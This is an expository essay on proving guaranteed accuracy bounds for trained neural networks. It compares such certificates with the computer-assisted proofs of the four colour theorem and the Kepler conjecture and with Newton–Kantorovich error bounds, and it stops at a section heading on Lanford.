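# What computer-assisted mathematical proofs teach about certifying neural network behaviour

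## What it means to certify a trained network

A certificate for a neural network is a mathematical proof that one particular trained network performs at or above a stated level. The proof covers the whole range of inputs its theorem describes, including inputs nobody has tried. A test, by contrast, runs the network on a sample of inputs and counts the successes, so performance on other inputs has to be inferred statistically.

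In a computer-assisted proof, people reduce a theorem to many cases or to one detailed computation, and a computer checks the cases or carries out the computation. This is Bjorn Poonen's definition in *Machine-Assisted Proofs ICM 2018 Panel* (Davenport, Poonen and colleagues, 2018). The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture both have proofs of this kind. A certificate for a network can divide the labour in the same way. People supply an account of how the network works, and a computation bounds everything the account leaves out, which is where most of the difficulty lies.

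### The network as a fixed function

A neural network is a function containing a great many numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Once training stops, the weights are constants, and the network is as definite a mathematical object as a polynomial. M denotes the network, x an input and M(x) the output.

Most of the arithmetic inside M is matrix multiplication. A layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a matrix of weights and passes the result on. A stack of such layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a product of matrices is a matrix, so designers put a nonlinear step between them. A common choice is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces every negative number with zero. A matrix, a nonlinear step and a second matrix make up a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

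Transformers, the family that includes today's language models, work on sequences of tokens (words, pieces of words or, in toy problems, numbers). They have an additional kind of layer, called attention. For each position in the sequence, an attention layer assigns a positive fraction to every position it can draw on, and these fractions sum to one. It then mixes information from those positions in those proportions.

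The last layer produces one score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and the network chooses the answer with the largest logit. Accuracy is the proportion of inputs on which that answer is right. The right answer's lead is its logit minus the largest of the other logits, so the network is right on an input when the lead is positive. Certifying accuracy means proving that the lead is positive on as many inputs as possible.

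### The theorem and its two parts

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the general form of the theorem. Take a probability distribution over inputs with their correct labels, and a scoring function f that compares a label with the network's output. The goal is a number b for which one can prove

E[ f(label, M(x)) ] ≥ b

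where E is the average over the distribution. If f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the left-hand side is the accuracy. Other choices of f give other measures of performance, and the template accommodates anything that somebody can define formally as a score. A property without a formal definition does not fit.

The input distribution matters as much as the score, since the theorem gives no guarantee about any other distribution. Gross and colleagues used a finite set of equally likely inputs, and their theorem covers the whole set. This makes their result global. Much of the earlier work on verifying networks is local, meaning it proves that small changes to one given input don't change the network's answer.

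A certificate of this kind relies on a computation, C, that takes a network's weights and returns a number. An ordinary mathematical argument, Q, proves that for every network M′ of the given architecture, whatever its weights, C(M′) is no greater than the true expected score of M′. Running C on the actual weights gives b, and the certificate consists of Q and a record of that run.

Because Q holds for all weights, a mistaken explanation of the network cannot lead to a false theorem. The explanation shapes the design of C, and if it fits the real weights badly, C returns a low number. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this arrangement as a verifier program that takes the weights and the explanation as inputs. The verifier should return as tight a bound as possible with little computation, but these aims conflict.

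At one extreme, a brute-force proof has C run the network on every input and average the scores. The bound is then exact, but the proof is as long as it could reasonably be. At the other extreme, C does no work and returns zero. "Accuracy is at least 0%" is true of every network, and it is the standard example of a vacuous bound, one that is correct but has almost no content.

Checking a network on every possible input quickly becomes infeasible as the inputs get longer. Gross and colleagues' main test case was a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list, with 64 possible values for each entry. There are about 16.8 million lists of four numbers, few enough for a computer to check them all. For lists of twenty, they estimate that checking every list would take around 2^148 arithmetic operations, or roughly 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3.

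A compact proof needs far less computation than brute force. It therefore has to handle many inputs at once, and a bound that covers a group of inputs has to hold for the worst member, which makes the bound less tight. Gross and colleagues measure this loss of tightness by dividing b by the true score. They measure the proof's length by the number of operations in the run of C, and the written argument Q is tiny by comparison.

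Understanding the network can recover some of the lost tightness. If we know why the members of a group behave alike, and the worst member is not much worse than the rest, one calculation can cover them all with little loss of tightness. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) takes as the approach's central idea that knowing how a network works should give a better bound for the same computation, so we can also judge an explanation by the quality of its bound. The paper builds its proof from a crosscoder, a tool that describes the activity in several layers of a network through one shared list of features. For a small language model that writes children's stories, the resulting bounds are somewhat informative within a single MLP layer but still vacuous for the whole model.

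### Structure, residual and slack

Suppose someone has worked out how a network chooses its answers and has written down a simplified network, called the idealised model, that does exactly this. The idealised model captures the structure, which is the part of the network that a human-understandable account explains. The residual is the difference between the real weights and the idealised ones.

Suppose the idealised model scores the right answer 5 points above the next-best answer on some input. The residual may change that lead, and the slack is how much it can change the result before the claim fails, which is 5 points here.

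If a proof limits the shift to at most 3, the real lead is at least 2, so the network is certainly right on this input and the input can be counted in the certificate. If the best provable limit is 8, the proof shows only that the real lead is at least −3, so the network could be right or wrong. The input then can't be counted, even if the true shift is only 0.2 and the network is right with 4.8 points to spare. Running the network on this input would show whether it is right, but doing that for every input is brute force.

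A limit of 8 and a true shift of 0.2 can describe the same weights. Suppose the residual consists of 400 small terms, each of which moves the lead by 0.02 in one direction or the other. If all of them move it the same way, the lead shifts by 8. If 205 move it one way and 195 the other, it shifts by 0.2. A proof that limits the size of each term but has no information about the signs must allow for the first case, so 8 is a worst-case bound, which holds however the unknown parts combine.

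Gross and colleagues call this treatment of the unexplained parts "pessimal ablation". Ablation is a routine check in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse engineer algorithms from trained weights. A researcher overwrites the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out, for instance with zeros, and checks whether the network still performs well. Pessimal ablation uses the replacement values that hurt performance most. A proof needs this version because ordinary ablation can show only that the omitted parts hardly matter in practice.

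The certificate in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) follows the example above almost step for step. The computation averages the real weights according to the explanation, which produces the idealised model. It then finds the right answer's lead in that model and bounds the distance between the real logits and the idealised ones. The right answer's logit may fall while a rival's rises, so if each logit moves by at most 1.5 points, the lead can shrink by at most 3.

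If all inputs are equally likely, b is the share of inputs for which the argument proves the network correct, with the rest counted as wrong. An argument that works for 90% of inputs proves an accuracy of at least 90%, whatever the network does on the others. But if the provable limit on the shift is 8 for every input and no input has that much slack, b is zero.

A bound can be large because the explanation fits the network badly or because the proof is too pessimistic, and the bound alone does not show which. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, study small interpretable networks that researchers use as stand-ins for parts of a language model, and ask how far a stand-in can stray from the original near a given sentence. A verifier proves an upper limit on the worst-case gap, and a search for bad cases finds a gap that actually occurs, which is a lower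 limit. For GPT-2, both limits rise in the later layers, so the stand-ins do get worse there, and the verifier's pessimism cannot be the only reason the upper limit rises. These results are local and cover one layer at a time, because current verifiers cannot carry the calculation through the full model. A limit on the gap inside a layer is also not yet a bound on accuracy.

### Computing with ranges

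The usual tool for producing guaranteed limits is interval arithmetic, which computes with ranges that are certain to contain the true values, even after rounding. Adding two ranges means adding their lower ends and adding their upper ends, so [1, 2] + [3, 5] = [4, 7]. Subtracting gives the range from the smallest possible difference to the largest, so [3, 5] − [1, 2] = [1, 4]. Computers work in binary with finitely many digits, so they have to round even 1/10, which has no exact binary form (Alonso Mozo, Hénot and Lappicy, 2025, *A Practical Guide to Rigorously Locate Periodic Orbits in Discrete Dynamics*). An interval program therefore rounds every lower end down and every upper end up.

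Interval arithmetic is useful for proofs because one calculation can cover infinitely many inputs. One can prove that f(x) < c for every x in a range by evaluating f once on the whole range and checking that the upper end of the result is below c. *Linear dependence of time-frequency shifts of a Schwartz function* (2026) applies the method in pure mathematics. An argument on paper reduces the problem to an estimate at finitely many grid points, and a variant of interval arithmetic supplies the guaranteed bounds. The extra running time is acceptable. Harald Helfgott, another of the panellists in Davenport and colleagues, estimates that interval arithmetic takes roughly eight times as long to run as ordinary code.

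Gross and colleagues ran their computations in floating-point arithmetic, while their argument Q concerns exact real numbers. They described what a proof would need to close that gap but left the work for later. Interval arithmetic could deal with the rounding, but it doesn't protect against an error in Q or a bug in C. Those errors call for a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle or HOL Light that checks every logical step of a proof.

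Interval arithmetic has one serious weakness, which is that it can overestimate the range of an expression when a variable appears more than once. If x lies in [1, 2], then x − x is zero, but the rule for subtraction gives [1 − 2, 2 − 1] = [−1, 1] because it treats the two occurrences of x as if they could take different values. The result is correct, since it contains zero, but it is far too wide.

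The width of the computed range depends on how one writes the formula. *Computer-Assisted Proofs* (2025), a set of lecture slides from ENS de Lyon, gives the example of x² − x + 1 for x in [−2, 1]. Evaluating this as written gives the range [0, 7]. Rewriting it as x(x − 1) + 1 gives a wider range, [−2, 7]. Completing the square gives (x − ½)² + ¾, where x occurs only once, and evaluating that form gives the exact range, [¾, 7].

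Without the algebra, one can cut the range into pieces and treat each separately. Using ten pieces narrows the answer for x − x from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1], but takes ten times the work. For a function of twenty variables, ten pieces per variable make 10^20 boxes, so the method is effectively brute force again.

Networks contain many expressions like x − x, because the same number feeds into hundreds of neurons whose outputs are added and subtracted in later layers. If two neurons both pass x along and a later layer subtracts one from the other, their joint effect is zero, but a range calculation that bounds them separately gives [−1, 1]. Someone who has noticed the cancellation can build it into Q and do the subtraction first. Multiplying out the matrices exactly would also reveal it, but a compact proof is meant to avoid that much computation. A residual in which nobody has found a pattern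 is called noise. Nobody knows which cancellations to build in for noise, even when measurements suggest that nearly everything cancels, so it is unclear how to prove a useful limit on that part of the network.

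## Splitting a claim into an idea and a finite check: the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture

The four colour theorem covers every map anyone could draw, and the Kepler conjecture covers every way of packing equal balls into infinite space. A computer cannot go through infinitely many cases, so in both proofs a human argument first showed that any counterexample would lead to something on a finite list, and a computer then eliminated everything on the list. The early lists for the four colour theorem were too long, or contained items that the computer could not eliminate, so people kept changing the argument until the computation succeeded.

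### Twelve units of charge

The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map on a plane so that countries sharing a stretch of border have different colours. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. Modern proofs turn the map into a graph. Each country becomes a vertex (a dot), and an edge (a line) joins two vertices when their countries share a border. The task is then to colour the vertices with four colours so that no edge joins two of the same colour. Extra edges can only make this harder, so it is enough to prove the theorem for triangulations, which are graphs whose regions, including the one outside, all have three sides. The degree of a vertex is the number of edges that meet there.

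If the four colour theorem were false, there would be a minimal counterexample, which is a smallest triangulation that needs a fifth colour. Four colours would be enough for every smaller planar graph. The proof shows that no minimal counterexample exists.

Let V, E and F be the numbers of vertices, edges and regions in a triangulation. Euler's formula is V − E + F = 2. Every region has three edges and every edge borders two regions, so 3F = 2E. Substituting F = 2E/3 into Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6. Each edge adds one to the degree of two vertices, so the degrees sum to 2E, which is 6V − 12. Now give each vertex v a charge of 6 − d(v), where d(v) is its degree. The total charge is

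Σ (6 − d(v)) = 6V − (6V − 12) = 12

however large the map is.

Since the total is positive, some vertex has positive charge and therefore a degree of 5 or less. In 1879 Alfred Kempe tried to prove the theorem by showing that a minimal counterexample cannot contain such a vertex. If the vertex has degree 3, we can remove it, colour the smaller graph, and put the vertex back in a colour that none of its three neighbours has.

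Degree 4 is harder, because the neighbours may use all four colours, say red, green, blue and yellow in order around the missing vertex. The vertices that can be reached from the red neighbour through only red and blue vertices form a chain. If this chain misses the blue neighbour, swapping red and blue along it turns the red neighbour blue, which frees red for the missing vertex. If the chain includes the blue neighbour, it separates the green neighbour from the yellow one, so swapping green and yellow along the green neighbour's chain frees green. Mathematicians call such a swap a Kempe change. For degree 5 Kempe made two swaps at once, and in 1890 Percy Heawood showed that this does not always work.

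Later attempts replaced the single vertex of degree 5 with larger pieces. A configuration is a small piece of a triangulation with a stated degree for each vertex. It is reducible if it cannot occur in a minimal counterexample. A list of configurations is unavoidable if every triangulation that could be a minimal counterexample contains at least one of them. Finding an unavoidable list of reducible configurations therefore proves the theorem.

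To prove that a list is unavoidable, mathematicians use discharging, a method Heinrich Heesch published in 1969. They assume that a triangulation contains nothing on the list, then move charge between nearby vertices according to fixed rules. The total charge is positive and moving it doesn't change the total, so some vertex must have positive charge at the end. If the rules would leave every vertex with zero or negative charge, the assumption was wrong.

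Wilson (2016), in *Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem*, illustrates the method with a result Paul Wernicke proved in 1904. If a triangulation has no vertex of degree below 5, it must contain a vertex of degree 5 next to one of degree 5 or 6. Suppose there is no such pair. Then every neighbour of a degree-5 vertex has degree 7 or more. Each degree-5 vertex starts with a charge of 1 and gives one-fifth of a unit to each of its five neighbours, so it ends with zero. Vertices of degree 6 stay at zero.

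A vertex of degree d ≥ 7 starts with a charge of 6 − d. Its neighbours form a ring around it, and no two vertices of degree 5 are adjacent, so at most half of the neighbours have degree 5. The vertex therefore receives at most d/10 and ends with at most 6 − 9d/10, which is negative. No vertex now has positive charge, but the charges still sum to 12. This contradiction proves the result.

Wernicke's list is unavoidable, but to prove the theorem, its members would also have to be reducible. *A new way to prove configuration reducibility using gauge theory* (2024), which looks for an alternative to the usual reducibility test, notes that Kempe changes cannot prove two adjacent vertices of degree 5 reducible. A list that proves the theorem needs many more configurations, and larger ones.

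### How a computer tests a configuration

Suppose a minimal counterexample contains some configuration. If we remove the configuration, the remaining graph is smaller, so it has a four-colouring. This gives a colouring of the ring, the vertices around the hole. If the ring's colouring extends into the hole, the whole graph has a four-colouring, which is a contradiction. If it doesn't, Kempe changes outside the hole may turn it into one that does.

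Nobody knows what the rest of the graph looks like, so the test has to succeed for every colouring of the ring and every way the chains outside might connect. It allows for the worst case outside the ring, as a network certificate does for a residual. But the outside lies in a plane, so no green-yellow chain can cross a red-blue chain between two ring vertices. Kempe used this fact for degree 4, and it is the only fact about the outside that the computer needs.

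*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a program tests whether a configuration is "D-reducible". The program first marks the ring colourings that extend directly into the hole. In each later round it marks a colouring if, however the chains outside connect, some Kempe change turns it into one already marked. The configuration is D-reducible if every colouring eventually gets marked, and it fails the test if a round adds no marks while some colourings are still unmarked.

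A configuration that fails the test may still be "C-reducible". To check this, one replaces the configuration with a smaller piece and colours the resulting graph, which is possible because that graph is smaller than the minimal counterexample. The smaller piece rules out some ring colourings, so the test has to cover fewer of them.

In 1913 George Birkhoff gave the first important example, proving by hand that a diamond of four vertices of degree 5 is reducible. Its ring has six vertices and 31 essentially different colourings. Sixteen extend directly, and the other fifteen extend after Kempe changes. The number of colourings grows quickly with the size of the ring. Wilson gives 199,291 for a ring of fourteen and over 16 million for a ring of eighteen. The proof was therefore feasible in the 1970s only if the rings were kept small.

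### Changing the rules when the computer fails

In 1970 Heesch tried a simple discharging rule, under which each vertex of degree 5 shares its charge equally among its negatively charged neighbours. This left about 8,900 configurations to test, with rings of up to eighteen vertices. The problem was now finite but still too large. Appel and Haken later estimated that testing a configuration with an eighteen-vertex ring would take over 100 hours on average, so a thousand such configurations would take a fast computer about eleven years.

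In 1971 Yoshio Shimamoto, who directed the computer centre at Brookhaven National Laboratory, showed that the four colour theorem would follow if a single configuration with a ring of fourteen were D-reducible. Heesch recognised it from his list of D-reducible configurations, but Shimamoto asked for a new check. After 26 hours the computer found that it was not D-reducible, so the proof failed.

Haken decided to concentrate on the discharging rules rather than on faster reducibility tests. From late 1972 Appel and Haken had a computer apply a set of rules and list the configurations that appeared near vertices with positive charge. Every two weeks or so they changed the rules or the program, and the list shrank. They avoided configurations with features that Heesch had noticed in irreducible ones, so as not to waste computer time on tests likely to fail.

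Late in 1975 Appel and Haken ran into barriers of degree-6 vertices. These vertices have zero charge, and the rules only moved charge between immediate neighbours, so it could not get past them. Haken solved this by letting charge jump over the barrier. Rewriting the program for this would have been a huge job, so they carried out the final version of the discharging by hand. This was laborious, but it let them make small changes as they went, and they found enough improvements to keep every ring to fourteen vertices or fewer.

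In the first half of 1976 they looked for configurations that might cause trouble and tested each one immediately. They allowed a test 90 minutes on one IBM computer or 30 minutes on a faster model. If the computer had not proved the configuration reducible by then, they abandoned it and used other configurations instead, adjusting the rules where necessary. Changing the rules can help because only vertices that end with positive charge need a reducible configuration nearby. If the new rules move the excess charge elsewhere, the original neighbourhood no longer needs one.

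The final procedure had 487 rules, by Wilson's count. Appel and Haken examined about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and the computer took about 1,200 hours to test some 2,000 configurations. Their first complete list had 1,936 configurations. After they removed duplicates and any configuration that contained another, the published list had 1,482, and they later cut it to 1,405. They did not try to find the shortest possible list. Appel pointed out that it makes no sense to replace twelve configurations that take five minutes with one that takes two hours.

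Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1997), in *The Four-Colour Theorem*, found a simpler proof by the same method, with 633 configurations and 32 rules. They put Appel and Haken's rules at "300+". They multiplied all charges by ten, so the total is 120 and every rule moves one or two whole units. They also had a computer do most of the unavoidability check, in about 20 minutes. Testing the 633 configurations took about three hours on a workstation of the time.

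Their unavoidability proof must cover vertices of every degree, and they handle the lowest and highest degrees by hand. For a vertex of degree d ≥ 12, they prove that if no listed configuration is present, each neighbour sends it at most 5 units of charge. Its final charge is then at most 10(6 − d) + 5d = 60 − 5d, which is never positive. For degrees 5 and 6, they show that the outgoing charge equals the initial charge plus the incoming charge, so the final charge is zero. This leaves degrees 7 to 11 for the computer, with about 13,000 lines of case analysis, too many to check by hand.

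Robertson and colleagues say that the first seven rules are somewhat systematic but the others "were chosen by trial and error". They also describe several other ways of dividing the work. One simpler rule could replace three of the 32, but the list would need about 20 more configurations. A more powerful reducibility test would have cut the list to 591 configurations but took a lot of computing time. A very restricted test, with a handful of exceptions, would have needed about 900. They settled on 633 partly because it was easy to check by hand the remaining safety condition, that shrinking a configuration never joins a vertex to itself.

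This trial and error worked because plausible configurations usually turned out to be reducible. Robertson and colleagues examined 15,165 configurations that met some simple conditions and could reduce 14,051 of them, or about 93%. One failure was therefore unlikely to ruin the proof, since other configurations were usually available. Appel's daughter Laurel checked 700 pages of the 1976 proof and found about 800 mistakes, mostly typing errors. She corrected all but fifty immediately, and repairing the rest took five days.

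### More configurations for a stronger theorem

Later proofs have longer lists because they restrict which configurations they use or prove a stronger result. *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (Steinberger, 2009) uses only D-reducible configurations, which are simpler to work with, and needs 2,822 of them. Inoue and colleagues use 8,202. Earlier proofs guarantee that any triangulation that could be a minimal counterexample contains at least one reducible configuration. The theorem of Inoue and colleagues covers all triangulations and guarantees that the number of separate reducible configurations, or of short cycles that also let one split the problem, grows in proportion to the size of the graph.

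Inoue and colleagues can colour a graph of n vertices in time proportional to n log n, because they find many reducible configurations to remove at once. The method of Robertson and colleagues takes time proportional to n². The faster method has to handle flat regions, where every vertex has zero charge after discharging. A triangulation can have degree 6 everywhere except at twelve vertices of degree 5, so nearly all of it may be flat. For regions where every vertex has degree 6, Inoue and colleagues found a D-reducible configuration made up entirely of such vertices.

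The computer had to cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods, so Inoue and colleagues wrote a program that adapts how it groups them as it runs. Each group has to be small enough for one calculation to settle, but large enough to keep the number of groups manageable. A compact proof for a network involves the same compromise. The complete check takes a couple of hours on a 256-core computer. They found their list of configurations by running the same code repeatedly. Each time it reported neighbourhoods that contained no known configuration, they looked for new configurations to cover them, until it reported none.

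Inoue and colleagues say in the October 2026 revision of their paper that every correct proof of the four colour theorem still relies on a computer.

### From infinite space to fifteen balls

In 1611 Johannes Kepler stated that no packing of equal balls is denser than the face-centred cubic packing, the arrangement in a greengrocer's pyramid of oranges. Balls in this packing fill π/√18 of space, or about 74.05%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson proved the conjecture in 1998, following a strategy that László Fejes Tóth began to develop in the 1950s. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) presents a revised version that proof assistants have checked.

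Give every ball a radius of 1, so that the centres of any two balls are at least 2 apart. The theorem states that for every packing there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of centres within a distance r of the origin is at most

πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing by r³ turns the count into a density. The second term becomes c/r, which tends to zero as r grows, so the limiting density is at most π/√18.

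The proof starts by dividing space into cells whose shapes depend on the packing. A result called the cell cluster inequality then links the density of the whole packing to the surroundings of a single ball. Put the centre of that ball at the origin and consider the other centres at distances from 2 to 2.52. A centre at distance t gets a score of

f(t) = (2.52 − t)/(2.52 − 2),

so a ball that touches the central one scores 1, and the score falls steadily to 0 at distance 2.52. The "local annulus inequality" says that these scores never sum to more than 12. Hales and colleagues show that it is enough to prove this for at most 15 centres.

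In the face-centred cubic packing, each ball touches twelve others, and the next nearest centres are 2√2 (about 2.83) away. The sum is therefore exactly 12, and the local inequality has no slack for the best packing.

Fifteen centres in three dimensions have 45 coordinates, far too many to check directly with interval arithmetic. The proof therefore needs another human idea to break the problem into manageable parts.

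### Graphs and linear programs

Hales and colleagues show that any set of centres that violated the local inequality would determine a graph with one vertex for each centre. This graph would have to be "tame", which means, among other conditions, that its faces have between three and six sides. Only finitely many graphs are tame. A program lists them by starting with a polygon and dividing it in every permitted way. It goes through about two billion graphs in a few hours, and the final list has 18,762.

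The program's test for tameness is approximate. It may keep a graph that isn't tame, but it never discards one that is. Keeping an unnecessary graph adds some work later, while discarding a tame one would leave a gap in the proof. The computation C in a network certificate is one-sided in the same way.

Each graph on the list stands for a family of possible counterexamples. The distances and angles in any such counterexample would have to satisfy a system of inequalities, most of them nonlinear. To show that a system has no solution, Hales and colleagues replace each nonlinear quantity with a new variable. Their example is the system x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. Writing y for x² gives x + y ≤ 3, x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 4, which is impossible. The new system omits the condition y = x² and keeps only the bound y ≥ 4. All the inequalities are now linear, so linear programming, a standard method, can test them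 quickly.

If the linear system has no solution, neither does the original one. If it has a solution, the test is inconclusive, because the solution may break a relation that the linear system omits, just as interval arithmetic loses the link between the two terms of x − x. The test was inconclusive for about half of the graphs. For these, the program split the problem into cases, such as x ≤ a and x ≥ a, which allow tighter bounds on the other variables. The final total was 43,078 linear programs, which took about 15 hours to check.

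Another example from Hales and colleagues shows how the proof uses slack. Take the inequalities

x − √2·y ≤ π, x + y ≤ √35, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

The computer cannot store √2, π and √35 exactly, so it relaxes the system by rounding them up to 1.42, 3.15 and 6. Since x is at least 5, the rounded condition x + y ≤ 6 means that y is at most 1. Then x − 1.42y is at least 3.58, which exceeds the limit of 3.15 by 0.43, so the system has no solution. The excess would be about 0.56 with the exact numbers, so rounding reduces it but leaves enough for the proof. If the computer had rounded √35 up to 7, x = 5 and y = 2 would satisfy every inequality, and the test would fail to show that the original system has no solution.

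The program that solves the linear programs doesn't have to be trustworthy. It supplies a list of multipliers, one for each inequality, and a separate procedure corrects their small errors. Multiplying the inequalities by the corrected multipliers and adding them up gives a contradiction, in this example 0 ≤ −0.2974. A simple, reliable program can check that sum.

### Nonlinear inequalities

The remaining part of the computation took by far the most time. The proof depends on nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities with up to six variables each, involving square roots and trigonometric functions. Proving most of them means showing that at least one of several expressions is negative at every point of some box. Hales and colleagues did this with interval arithmetic after cutting the boxes into more than 23,000 pieces. It took about 5,000 processor-hours, partly because all the arithmetic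 ran inside a proof assistant, which is much slower than an ordinary program.

Plain interval arithmetic would have needed far too many pieces. For x between 1 and 2, the true range of x − arctan(x) is about [0.21, 0.89], but calculating separate ranges for x and arctan(x) and subtracting them gives [−0.11, 1.22], which doesn't even show that the expression is positive.

Hales and colleagues therefore use a Taylor approximation. At the midpoint, x = 1.5, the expression is about 0.52 and its slope is about 0.69. They also bound how quickly the slope can change. No point in the range is more than 0.5 from the midpoint, so the expression can differ from its midpoint value by at most 0.409. This places the expression within [0.108, 0.927], which proves that it is positive. The improvement comes from subtracting the slopes of x and arctan(x) before calculating any range, which accounts for x and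 arctan(x) rising together.

The number of pieces needed depends on the slack. With plain interval arithmetic, the error in the computed range shrinks roughly in proportion to the width of a piece. If the slack is half as large throughout a box, the pieces have to be half as wide, and with six variables there are 2^6, or 64, times as many of them. With a Taylor approximation, the error shrinks roughly with the square of the width, so about eight times as many pieces are enough. But if the slack is zero at some point, neither method can finish just by cutting the box into smaller pieces.

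### Where the slack is smallest

A few of the inequalities do have zero slack at one point. They state that f ≤ 0 on a box, and f equals zero at one corner. The computed range of f on a piece containing that corner may extend slightly above zero, however small the piece is. In Davenport and colleagues, Harald Helfgott describes the same difficulty in proving that one function stays below another near a point where they are equal. His remedy is to compare their derivatives there.

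Hales and colleagues deal with these cases in three steps. They use exact arithmetic to confirm that f is zero at the corner. Then they use interval arithmetic to prove that f is negative everywhere outside a small region around the corner. Inside the region, they prove that f decreases in every direction leading away from the corner. Interval arithmetic can prove this too, because each derivative stays a positive distance from zero even though f itself reaches zero.

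The cell cluster inequality connects the whole packing to a single ball. In an earlier book, Hales calls its proof "the most delicate computer estimate in the book". It breaks down into hundreds of nonlinear inequalities in at most six variables.

### Cutting up space differently

The 1998 proof divided space into pieces called decomposition stars. The revised proof uses a different division that Christian Marchal introduced, and its rules are better suited to a proof assistant. Hales and colleagues did as much of the original proof as they could by hand and used the computer as a last resort. In the revision, they gave the computer as much of the work as possible, which automated many laborious lemmas or made them unnecessary.

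The revision also changed the definition of a tame graph, which gave the computer more graphs to examine. An earlier formal version of the list had 2,771 graphs, and the program searched about 20 million to produce it. The revised list is nearly seven times as long, and the search is about a hundred times as large. But the number of linear programs fell from about 100,000 in the older proof, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), to 43,078 in the new one.

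The search for graphs involved a similar choice. A program can save time by abandoning a partly built graph once it clearly cannot become tame. If the program abandons too few graphs, the search takes too long, but the more it abandons, the harder it is to prove that it never eliminates a tame one. Hales and colleagues simplified the original criteria for abandoning graphs, accepting a larger search in return for an easier proof.

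### Yes-or-no answers and margins

Each check in the four colour proof has a yes-or-no answer, either about whether a configuration is reducible or about whether a neighbourhood contains a listed configuration. The charges are whole numbers or simple fractions, so the computer handles them without rounding. In the proof by Robertson and colleagues, many vertices end with a charge of exactly zero, and the bound 60 − 5d is zero at degree d = 12. This causes no difficulty, because the argument only needs the charge not to be positive.

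The computer in the Kepler proof works with ranges that are slightly too wide, so it can verify an inequality only if it holds with some margin. When the margin is small, dividing the problem into smaller pieces or calculating with more digits can often help. In the four colour proof, more computation cannot help a configuration that has definitely failed the reducibility test. Shimamoto could not use his configuration in his proof after it failed, even if it had come close to passing. When a configuration fails, the proof needs different configurations or different rules.

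Like the Kepler proof, and unlike the four colour proof, a network certificate depends on numerical slack. But one surviving graph would have left the Kepler conjecture unproved, whereas an input that the argument cannot settle only lowers the certified accuracy. Another difference is that Hales could redesign the cells and inequalities to make the computation easier, while someone certifying a trained network can change only the explanation and the bounding method, not the weights.

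| Theorem | Idea | Finite check | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four colour theorem (Robertson and colleagues) | The total charge is positive, so discharging leaves a positive vertex with a listed configuration nearby | 633 configurations (about 3 hours) and the neighbourhoods of vertices of degree 7 to 11 (about 20 minutes) | None needed, because the arithmetic is exact |
| Kepler conjecture (Hales and colleagues) | A counterexample would produce at most 15 centres that violate a local inequality and determine a tame graph | 18,762 graphs (a few hours), 43,078 linear programs (about 15 hours) and nearly 1,000 nonlinear inequalities (about 5,000 processor-hours) | Must exceed the errors from rounding and from ranges that are too wide; a few inequalities have zero slack at a corner and need a separate argument |

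## Starting from an approximate solution and bounding its error: Feigenbaum, Lorenz and Euler

The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture are both claims that no counterexample exists. Many theorems in analysis are instead claims that an equation has a solution with certain properties, even though nobody can write the solution down. A computer can often find an approximate solution, and mathematicians have a standard way of turning it into a proof that an exact one exists.

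Mathematicians first find an approximate solution by any means, including guesswork, because the proof doesn't depend on how they found it. They then bound its residual, the amount left over when the approximate solution is put into the equation. Finally, they prove a stability constant, which limits how far away a true solution can be for a residual of a given size. If the residual is small enough for that constant, a true solution exists nearby.

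### The square root of two

The number 1.4142 is an approximate solution of the equation x² = 2. The exact solutions are the points where f(x) = x² − 2 is zero. Since 1.4142² = 1.99996164, f(1.4142) = −0.00003836.

Newton's method improves a guess by dividing the failure by the slope of f and subtracting the result. The slope at 1.4142 is 2.8284. Keeping that slope fixed gives the map

N(x) = x − f(x)/2.8284,

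which leaves a point where it is exactly when f is zero there. Let Y be the distance that N moves the guess, which is 0.00003836/2.8284, or about 1.36×10⁻⁵. Let Z(r) be the largest factor by which N can stretch the distance between two points that lie within r of the guess. A simple form of the Newton–Kantorovich condition is

Y + Z(r)·r ≤ r, with Z(r) < 1.

If some r satisfies this, the equation has exactly one solution within r of the guess. N moves the guess by Y, and any other point within r lands at most Z(r)·r from where the guess lands, so N maps the interval into itself. N also brings points closer together, so repeated applications converge to a single point that N does not move.

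The slope of N at x is 1 − x/1.4142, so for r = 2×10⁻⁵, Z(r) is 2×10⁻⁵/1.4142, or about 1.4×10⁻⁵. The product Z(r)·r is about 3×10⁻¹⁰, so the left-hand side is still about 1.36×10⁻⁵. This is less than 2×10⁻⁵, so a true root lies within 2×10⁻⁵ of 1.4142.

A small failure doesn't prove that a root exists without the second number. The equation x² + 10⁻⁶ = 0 has no real root, since x² is never negative, yet the guess x = 0 gives a failure of only 10⁻⁶, about 38 times smaller than in the last example. Newton's method cannot start at 0 because the slope there is zero. At the guess x = 0.001, the failure is 2×10⁻⁶ and the slope is 0.002, which gives Y = 0.001 and Z(r) = r/0.001. Writing s for r/0.001 turns the condition into 1 + s² ≤ s, which no real number s satisfies.

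Simulations can mislead in a similar way. A computer usually follows a differential equation in short steps, each of which introduces an error. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (Rychlik, 2026) studies a system of two equations and Heun's method, a common stepping rule. Using interval arithmetic, Rychlik proves that the rule permanently traps a region of starting points near a cycle of four points. The true equations have no such cycle, so running the simulation for longer would make the false cycle look more convincing.

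### Lanford and the period-doubling constant

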